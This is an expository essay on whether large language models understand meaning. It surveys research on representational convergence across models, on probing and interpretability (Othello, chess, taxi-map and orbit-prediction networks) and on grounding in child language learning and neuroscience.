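If someone trains the same algorithm twice on the same text, the two vectors for "cat" will point in different directions, because training starts from random numbers. But a simple transformation, such as a rotation, will roughly align all the vectors from one run with those from the other. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) conclude in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the information is in the relations among the vectors, not in any single one. If Spanish words are related to one another in much the same way as English words are, a rotation might also turn English vectors into Spanish ones.

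In 2017 Guillaume Lample and colleagues found such a mapping without a dictionary or any translated texts. In their adversarial method, one network adjusted the vectors of one language while another learned to distinguish them from the vectors of the other language. Training continued until the two sets were hard to tell apart. The program then used the best matches as a provisional dictionary to refine the mapping. Ramidi and Scharp report that the resulting word translations matched or beat those of supervised methods for English–Italian and English–Spanish. Mikel Artetxe and colleagues instead started by listing each word's similarities to other words in order and comparing these lists across the two languages. This also worked for English and Finnish, where the adversarial method tends to fail.

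Bender and Koller said that translation learned without paired texts would seem to contradict their conclusion if it were as accurate as supervised translation. It is as accurate for single words in some pairs of languages. But they conceded too much, because someone who reads neither language and discovers that "perro" corresponds to "dog" has connected two words and still has no way to pick out a dog.

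Søgaard thinks the result shows more than this. He argues that if LLMs learned only syntax or inferential semantics, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without supervision. Since people can, he concludes that LLMs must have learned some referential semantics. His first premise is weak because Spanish and English speakers make much the same inferences about dogs, such as that they are animals, bark and need walks. Two networks that had learned only those inferences might therefore have patterns similar enough to match.

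He distinguishes two kinds of reference. *Weak* reference connects words to some representation of the world, such as the states of a vision model or recordings of brain activity. *Strong* reference connects them to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind, and adds that people generally have no direct access to the world either. But weak reference is easy to achieve. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that it links one representation to another and doesn't settle what the second one is about.

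Another possible objection is that the researchers, not the models, do the linking in these experiments. Søgaard answers with a test from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a match in structure gives a system's states content only if the match helps explain the system's success. Søgaard cites studies in which models did better at tasks when their structure was closer to that of databases of facts or of models for other languages. He also cites evidence that LLMs use arithmetic on their vectors to draw inferences. This makes it likely that models use the relations among their own vectors. However, a model doesn't use the rotation that maps English vectors onto Spanish ones when it writes an English sentence.

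### Matching words with pictures

Pictures make a better test, because a vision model's states depend on light from actual dogs. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by a team led by Schnaus that is close to Bender and Koller's test about the jumping dogs, in which nothing shows which text belongs with which photograph. The team looked for the pairing of a vision model's categories with a language model's words that best matched the similarities among the categories to the similarities among the words. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best match was sometimes entirely correct. A version that learned to label photographs without any paired examples got 51.1% right on a standard collection of ten categories, where guessing would get 10%.

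So text can help a learner match unlabelled pictures to the right names. But this task was far easier than Bender and Koller's. The researchers had already chosen ten words that had matching pictures, and Bender and Koller's task of saying which dogs are jumping requires more than knowing the word "dog".

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the much more general proposal that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In the hypothesis, text and images are like the shadows, and the networks are recovering what casts them.

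To measure agreement between vision and language models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it. They then listed the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the picture's caption, and counted how many items were on both lists. Language models that predicted text better tended to agree more with vision models. But the overlap was modest, at 13.5% for one typical pair of models, compared with about 1% by chance.

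Their theoretical argument uses an imagined world in which each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Two events then occur together equally often whether we count pictures or sentences, so networks that learn these frequencies will end up with the same structure. Ramidi and Scharp object that a lot of writing doesn't record any event. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English and in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents, but nobody has observed a dragon. They accept that the structure is shared but deny that this shows it is the structure of reality. The example fits Piantadosi and Hill's view rather well, since the word "dragon" has a stable role but no referent.

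The most striking success is between text models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They gave their program, vec2vec, a million vectors from each of two models, with the two sets made from different passages. The program learned to translate both sets into and out of a shared space. It was trained to recover the original vector after translating it to the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. The researchers then translated the vector of a new passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the other model belonged to the same passage. For models built on different base networks, it did between 82% and 100% of the time. Untranslated vectors matched no better than chance.

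Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Results also fell sharply for some pairs of models on medical records, to 1% at worst. With CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, accuracy ranged from almost zero to 72%, even though the items were still texts. All the other models had learned from text, so their agreement shows that different networks organise text alike but is weak evidence that they organise the world alike.

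### How much really converges?

Several papers from 2026 have weakened the case for the Platonic hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that bigger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On some measures, longer vectors resemble each other more by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, scored the mismatched pairs, and counted only similarity above that level.

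Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction removed most of the trend on measures that compare the whole layout. On the most common of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 on the measure that compares lists of neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other but not in how far apart they place them.

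Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think even this overstates the similarity. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the ten-item lists fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In the larger collection, a vision model's nearest match for a car may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make. Pairs of models that had both learned from images, or both from text, still shared between 35% and 62% of neighbours, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

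When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, agreement between words and pictures held steady at every size. The two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement until they reached 100 to 250 words, when it levelled off. These results are the most informative on the question because they show which part of the structure is shared as well as how much.

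*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the resemblance must come from architecture. But Gröger and colleagues had found that size inflates this measure, so the exact figures may not mean much. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the rival measures differ both in scale and in what they compare. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), what two models share depends on the criterion for a match, and how they were trained affects which criteria they reliably meet.

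### One pattern, many worlds

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a problem for the Platonic hypothesis. Even if two networks converged perfectly on the same structure, that would not determine what the structure is about.

The three words from the table show why. Their similarities were 0.98 for "cat" and "kitten", 0.36 for "cat" and "truck", and 0.49 for "kitten" and "truck". Suppose a vision model gives 0.95, 0.30 and 0.42 for pictures of the same things. There are six ways to pair the words with the pictures. The right one has a total mismatch of 0.16 (0.03 + 0.06 + 0.07), swapping cats and kittens gives 0.28, and the other four give more than 1. So the pattern picks out the right pairing, but narrowly. Now suppose the vision model also gives 0.97, 0.35 and 0.50 for pictures of cups, saucers and clouds. Pairing the words with those pictures gives a total mismatch of only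 0.03, so the pattern alone would match "cat" with cups rather than cats.

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this argument in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we are free to choose the relation, we can find one with whatever pattern we need among any three things, such as the moon, a spoon and last Tuesday. Saying that the world has a certain structure then tells us only that it contains enough things for that structure.

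Putnam later applied similar reasoning to a whole language. If "cat" referred to cups, "kitten" to saucers, and so on through the vocabulary, every verb and adjective could be reinterpreted to compensate. "Sleeps" would then apply to a cup exactly when the cat it replaces is asleep. Every sentence would stay true or false as before, so no number of true sentences could rule out the new scheme. The networks trained on equations of T and F faced the same problem in identifying which symbol meant true.

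Søgaard replies that we aren't free to choose the relation here, as Newman's argument requires. The measure of similarity between an LLM's vectors is fixed, and many of the relations are ones that people recognise, such as being a kind of something. That settles the relation on the LLM's side of the match, but the other side needs one too. A vision model has one, because its training gave it a way of comparing pictures, but the world contains countless relations and nothing in it determines which to use. The reply therefore works for weak reference but not for strong reference.

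Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses the problem to argue that LLMs understand nothing. He imagines two communities, such as people and intelligent ants, in worlds so different that they have no concept in common. Since one set of concepts of a certain size exists, he says, another of the same size is possible. The ants' words could also follow one another with the same probabilities as ours. The choice of sounds is arbitrary, so the ants could even use our words. A model trained on either community's text would learn the same thing, and what it learned would not determine whether a word stood for the human concept or the ant one. Nissani calls this an ambiguity barrier.

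The step about probabilities needs more support, because the existence of one pattern doesn't show that a completely different world could produce it. The example of cups, saucers and clouds had only three similarities to match, but ten words have 45 and 10,000 words have almost 50 million. The unevenness of the pattern matters as much as its size. If every word were equally similar to every other, all pairings would fit equally well, but some words have many near neighbours and others have hardly any. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Brett Roads and Bradley Love in which the correct match between words and images became easier to find as the number of concepts grew.

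Nissani says that a possible alternative, however unlikely, is enough to prevent understanding. But by that standard, people would understand very little of what they have worked out from evidence. The results of Koepke and colleagues are a more practical worry. Words and pictures agree mainly on broad categories, so a learner who relied on structure would probably match "cat" and "truck" to the right things but could easily mix up closer pairs, such as "cat" and "kitten".

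A rich pattern also needs something to match. Schnaus's program had pictures, but a model trained only on text has nothing to compare the pattern with. It is like Michael's octopus before he reaches the shore, able to learn quickly what the words stand for if somebody shows him a few things. If the model's words already refer to cats and not cups, something other than the pattern must determine that, such as the history to which externalists appeal. The same is true of people, because a brain's states could also share their structure with some world of cups. Yet hardly anyone concludes that people don't mean cats by "cat".

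## What do studies of the inside of models show?

Many of the arguments so far depend on what happens inside a network, which researchers can study by recording and changing any number it computes. In 2023 the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argued that the debate should focus on this kind of evidence. Because a model can get a good test score in many different ways, she thought the scores mattered less than the representations and procedures behind them. She also thought it was premature to conclude that LLMs lack symbols or grounding. Her proposal suits people who hold a model-based account of understanding, because they want to know whether a system is more like LOOK-UP, which stores a table of old observations, or EQUATION, which uses a formula.

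### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, like the ones Jin and Rinard used to track a robot on its grid. A linear probe multiplies each number in the network's internal state by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. A positive total means "yes", and any other total means "no". Suppose a state has only two numbers, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is −3. The state (4, 1) gives 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, which means "yes", and (1, 2) gives 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, which means "no". Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, then test it on new ones.

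An accurate probe shows that the information can be extracted from the network, but the network may not use it. Similarly, someone could work out from supermarket receipts which customers are vegetarian, but the till doesn't use that fact to add up the bill. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network, so researchers often run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

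To test whether a network uses information in its internal state, researchers change part of that state and let the network continue running. If the output changes to match the altered information, the network was probably relying on that part. Researchers can also switch a part off (ablation) or turn it up (steering). However, a large change can put the network in a condition that never occurs in ordinary use, and its behavior then may not reflect how it normally works.

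Probes find only what researchers think to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can help them find candidates they hadn't thought of. It is a second network, trained on the model's internal states, that learns to rewrite each state as a combination of items from a very long list, with a penalty for using many. Researchers call these items features and name each one after looking at the texts that activate it. They then try to trace circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, survey this work and draw on it heavily, but they acknowledge a dispute about whether sparse autoencoders find a model's real features or sometimes just statistical artefacts.

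### A board the network never saw

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only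 0.02%.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or more they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, against about 26% for the untrained network, so their accuracy can't have come from the probes alone.

Next, the researchers edited the internal state until the probe's reading changed for a single disc, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The impossible positions are the best evidence, because the network can't have learned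 statistics about them.

Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever is about to move. A disc that stays black therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so a linear probe for "black" has no fixed pattern to find. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked, and simple addition and subtraction on the internal state was enough to control the network's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version.

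Results from chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and built an opponent that plays only legal moves but picks those most likely to lead the model to make an illegal reply. None of the models reliably made legal moves. One was trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games. When it chose the moves for both sides, with any illegal moves by White corrected, it made an illegal move in 17% of games. Against this opponent, it did so in 97% of games.

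Another of their opponents chose the moves that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. If the model relied on what the probe was reading, this opponent should have caused more illegal moves than one that played at random. For the same model it caused fewer, 54% compared with 67%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the boards recovered by the probes played no causal role. However, their probes read only the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move. In Othello, the best probes were clearly more accurate one layer earlier, so the chess models may have used a representation of the board that this test missed. Illegal moves also don't show that a model has no representation of the board, since people playing chess blindfolded attempt them even when they have some idea where the pieces are.

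### Places, dates and languages

These networks learned only games, which are tiny worlds. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama 2, a family of ordinary LLMs with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran names through the model, saved its internal state at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes that turned the state into a latitude and longitude, or into a date. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), which looks for the same kind of map of 117 landmarks in the human body, reports that the places came from the whole world, the United States and New York City. The probes also passed a test in which Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole blocks of the data.

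*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used their data with a newer probe that can find curved arrangements as well as straight lines. It used 29,503 songs, books and films from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, and kept half of each for testing. The probe found a curve for release dates and a surface for locations in the smallest Llama 2 model.

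The Reno example relied on an invented internal state that tracked where cities are, and these results make it more plausible that real models have one. People tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a network could form a rough map from which names appear together. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that probes trained on geographical distance also gave low errors on new places, in two older models. Neither the map's origin nor the probes' accuracy can settle whether a model uses its map when someone asks the way to Reno.

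Anthropic's researchers have identified features in its Claude models and intervened on them. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, even indirectly, and when the model was shown pictures of it. Only that bridge produced the strongest activations, so the feature was more specific than one for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature affects the model's output, but such an extreme setting is weak evidence of how the model uses the feature in ordinary conversation.

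In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" instead. A model that had only learned which strings follow which in each language would not be expected to share features in this way. A sceptic can still say that the shared features only connect "small" with "petit", as a bilingual dictionary does, but this objection is weaker against the bridge feature, because pictures activate it too.

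### A map that falls apart

A network could use an internal map that is full of mistakes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a way to test whether a map is coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

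A network can pass the obvious test, whether each move it produces is legal, with almost no information about the game. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead. If two taxis are at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are open to both, however they got there. In the *compression* test, a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. If the taxis are at different intersections, some series of turns is possible for one but not the other. In the *distinction* test, the network should accept that series only for the taxi that can follow it. The tests rest on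 the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which any two distinct states of a system like this one differ in what can come next, although the difference may take many steps to appear.

The researchers trained networks on three kinds of journey: the shortest route, the shortest route after random changes to street lengths, and random wandering. To test how the networks handled detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the direction a network had chosen with a different legal one.

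| Training journeys | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Distinctions found | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The network in the first row found the shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could usually locate the taxi, yet a 1% chance of a detour at each step cut its valid routes to 69%. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by routes from the network trained on random journeys. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes with mistakes inserted at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just occasional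 slips. In Harvard University's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa compares this to being given one map of Manhattan after a right turn and a different one after a left turn.

The network behind the nonsensical published map handled detours very well, and 97% of its routes were valid even with a 50% chance of a detour at each step. The networks that broke down at detours were different ones, trained only on efficient journeys in which taxis seldom went the wrong way. Training data made a similar difference in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed both tests and the one trained on championship games failed them. So learning to predict can produce a coherent map, but this depends heavily on whether the training data cover unusual cases.

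The researchers also ran the tests on LLMs, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but its compression score was 0.21 because it often gave different answers about which clues could be added to two sets that allowed the same seating plans. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the method is more useful than the score.

### Kepler or Newton?

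In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the law that explains them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

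The researchers tested how the network generalises from a little new data. A physicist who knew Newton's laws and saw a few examples of the force on a planet would predict the others correctly. They fine-tuned the network to predict forces and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the program found cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and for each of four other samples it found a different formula. A simpler method that received the true positions, speeds and masses did recover Newton's law.

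A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so training may have given the network little pressure to keep track of it. Vafa and colleagues tried again with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong. They also fine-tuned Othello networks to reconstruct the board. The reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed the same moves as the real board. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to find legal moves, which was all their training rewarded.

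Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the network's failure on the planetary task to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens didn't indicate that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and the network learned only roughly which tokens were near each other. It therefore couldn't measure distances accurately enough to discover a law that depends on them.

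Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to its training examples so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also let it see only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. This makes sense, because over a short time step t,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × t².

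The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. With a long history the network can continue the curve, but with only two positions it needs the acceleration. So the earlier failure didn't show a limit on what a network can learn from prediction. But restricting the network to recent positions gave it part of Newton's answer, since a person had to know that the older ones weren't needed. A network that fits ellipses also has a model of orbits, though it is Kepler's model rather than Newton's.

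### One principle or many tricks

Beckmann and Queloz think we should ask which kinds of understanding LLMs have, instead of whether they understand. They start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of it.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. Interventions suggest that models store many such facts in the layers that process each token after attention has gathered information from the others. They cite the Othello network as evidence that a model can also track changing facts. *Principled understanding*, the highest level, requires a model to have found a rule that connects many facts.

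The best example from these studies of a model learning a rule is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113". In this arithmetic, counting returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers switched off parts of the network at different stages of training and found that a general method had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers.

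The method turns each number into an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle, and combines the angles using formulas such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Sums above 112 wrap around automatically because the angles repeat after a full circle. One circle isn't precise enough, because the right answer, 13, would score 1 and the neighbouring answer, 12, would score 0.998. On a circle that turns 40 times as fast, 12 would score −0.61. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

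This is hard to describe as memorised text, and it meets many of the conditions philosophers have set for understanding an explanation. But a pocket calculator also applies a general rule for addition, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network found its rule by itself. That would matter if understanding depends on a system's history, but their own account is about the connections inside the system.

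Beckmann and Queloz are more cautious about what large models usually do. To add 36 and 59, a Claude model uses one pathway to estimate that the answer is about 92 and others to calculate that it ends in 5, or in 95, which together give 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway favours sports in general while another favours basketball. Even the Othello network uses many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when someone plays on a certain square with certain neighbours occupied. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some principled and others shallow, that run in parallel.

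A bad mechanism can therefore override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other circuits that respond to whether the premises sound plausible can outweigh it. So a model may answer correctly without using the principle it has, or answer wrongly despite having it. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better at overriding them in favour of a few unifying principles. That seems true of physicists at work, but less obviously true of people doing mental arithmetic in a shop.

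### The jet stream objection

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an objection from a sceptic who accepts the probing results. A climate model can simulate jet streams without containing any variable for them, and someone with the right knowledge could train a program to pick them out from its numbers. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the sceptic sees no reason to say that a network understands an Othello board because a probe can find one inside it.

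They give three answers. First, a simple linear probe can read the Othello board, so the information is easy to extract. Second, the patterns for neighbouring squares lie near each other, in an arrangement that resembles the board. They admit that Li and colleagues found a weaker version of this in a comparison with random data. Third, editing the network's representation of the board changes its moves.

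These answers rebut the idea that the network has learned only surface statistics about moves. They give us less reason to distinguish it from the climate model, which is laid out like the Earth and will forecast different weather if someone changes its winds. The sceptic can say that both systems contain a useful structure and neither understands it. Beckmann and Queloz could accept that the climate model has a very minimal kind of understanding, or they could add a condition that only the network meets, but the experiments give no reason to prefer either option.

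The experiments bear more directly on whether the network's states are about anything. The researchers supply the probe's labels, and here too one pattern could fit many worlds. But on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether a state is about something depends on whether training kept it because it carried information about that thing, and the Othello network needs information about the board to find legal moves. Their argument is therefore stronger here than it was for Reno, where a state might track only what raters believed.

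Someone can accept all this and still say that the network doesn't understand Othello, because it has never wanted to win. In the Harvard article, the philosopher Cheryl Chen makes a broader claim about ChatGPT, that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world". No circuit that researchers find inside a model could meet that requirement by itself.

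## Does meaning require senses, a body or a life among other people?

The claim that understanding requires being embedded in the world fits how people learn to talk. Children learn their first words from other people while looking at and handling the things those people are talking about. But anyone proposing a theory of meaning has to explain which parts of this process are essential and which are just how humans happen to do it. Some of the best evidence comes from people who have had to do without one of these parts.

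### Learning with others, and learning without sight

In 2003 the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American babies twelve short sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. Afterwards these babies were better at telling apart two Mandarin speech sounds than babies who had similar sessions in English. Babies who only saw or heard recordings of the Mandarin speakers did no better than the English group.

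That experiment was about speech sounds, but in the early 1990s Dare Baldwin studied how toddlers learn words. An adult waited until a toddler was looking at one unfamiliar toy, then looked at a different one and named it with a made-up word. By about 18 months, toddlers usually took the word to name the toy the adult was looking at, so they weren't simply linking it to whatever they were seeing when they heard it.

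Children may be able to learn words from an adult who isn't in the room. In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from an adult on a video call, but not from a recording of the adult talking to another child. The call apparently helped because the adult responded to them.

These results show what helps children, who hear far less language than an LLM reads, and they don't rule out other ways of learning. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child had worn at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The network never took part in a conversation. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The child's head movements did give it some help by pointing the camera at interesting things.

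People who are blind from birth can still hold conversations. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli. When they asked her to "look up", she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tipped their faces upwards. She used "look" to mean exploring with her hands, but she knew that other people look with their eyes.

In 2019 Judy Kim and colleagues tested what blind and sighted adults knew about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so this result would be odd if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions. The blind participants seemed instead to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. In a later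 study by the same researchers, blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to know the usual colour of a particular thing, but they were as good at judging whether two things of the same kind would share a colour, as two lemons probably would and two cars might not.

Language can teach people a great deal about a kind of experience they have never had, especially if they can reason from what they hear. This is the best human evidence for what text might do for a model. But a blind person can still hold a lemon, smell it and ask someone about it. Her success shows that language can make up for one missing sense, but for a model it would have to make up for all of them at once, which is much harder.

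### What the brain does with a sentence

A reader can easily follow the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another" without wondering how the man does it. He might scrape the glue off with a knife or press the two pieces together. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) use this sentence to distinguish shallow understanding, which stops at the words, from deep understanding, which builds a model of the situation. They propose that deep understanding requires the brain to export information from its language system to other systems.

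The language system, a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about someone walking her dog, and severe damage to it can leave a person's knowledge of the world intact. Casto and colleagues infer that this system represents only a rough meaning, drawn from how people use words, and compare it to early text-only models such as GPT-2.

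Casto and colleagues' best evidence for export concerns thinking about other people's minds. A region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes becomes active when someone reads about a character's beliefs, and also when they watch a silent film that makes them think about beliefs. It doesn't respond this way to a logically similar passage that calls for an inference about a physical representation. The evidence is weaker for other systems. In one study, reading "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas at or near those that control the mouth, arm and leg, but researchers still disagree about when this happens and whether understanding depends on it. Casto and colleagues concede that activity in these regions wouldn't prove that someone had understood, since the person might be trying to picture the scene and failing.

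They think the closest parallel to export in an LLM is a language model connected to separate programs for vision, physics or logic, but they add that models trained only on text can develop specialised parts of their own. Their standards for the brain suggest a test. Researchers could look for a part of a network that tracks what people believe when the input is a silent film, then see whether it also becomes active when the model reads a story. Switching it off should make the model's answers about beliefs worse without affecting its grammar. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude meets a small part of this test, because both pictures and text activate it, but a feature for one landmark is much less than a model of places.

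The proposal doesn't require the receiving systems to have learned from a body, although in people they did, because people have bodies. A system that models minds needs information about minds, and novels contain a lot of it. If exporting a sentence to such a system makes understanding deep, the important question about an LLM is how good its internal models are. The brain scans don't show how an LLM has to acquire those models.

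### Rating a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales and compared the results with ratings from two large surveys of people. Seven scales were general, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with different parts of the body.

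For each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
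| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Actions (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The text-only models did fairly well on some general scales but matched people on none of the scales for senses or actions. Training on images seems to have helped, because GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, but a general increase in ability wouldn't obviously favour the visual scales. Gemini was also trained on images and still matched people on no sensory scale, so images alone weren't enough.

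Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that a model's ratings of words could become much more like people's without any new senses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of some words, then tested it on others. The correlation between the pattern of similarities among its ratings and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had not just memorised English words with their numbers. But when the researchers rewrote the training material as questions and answers, the model hardly improved at giving ratings, so much of what it had learned from the ratings was probably how to do the rating task.

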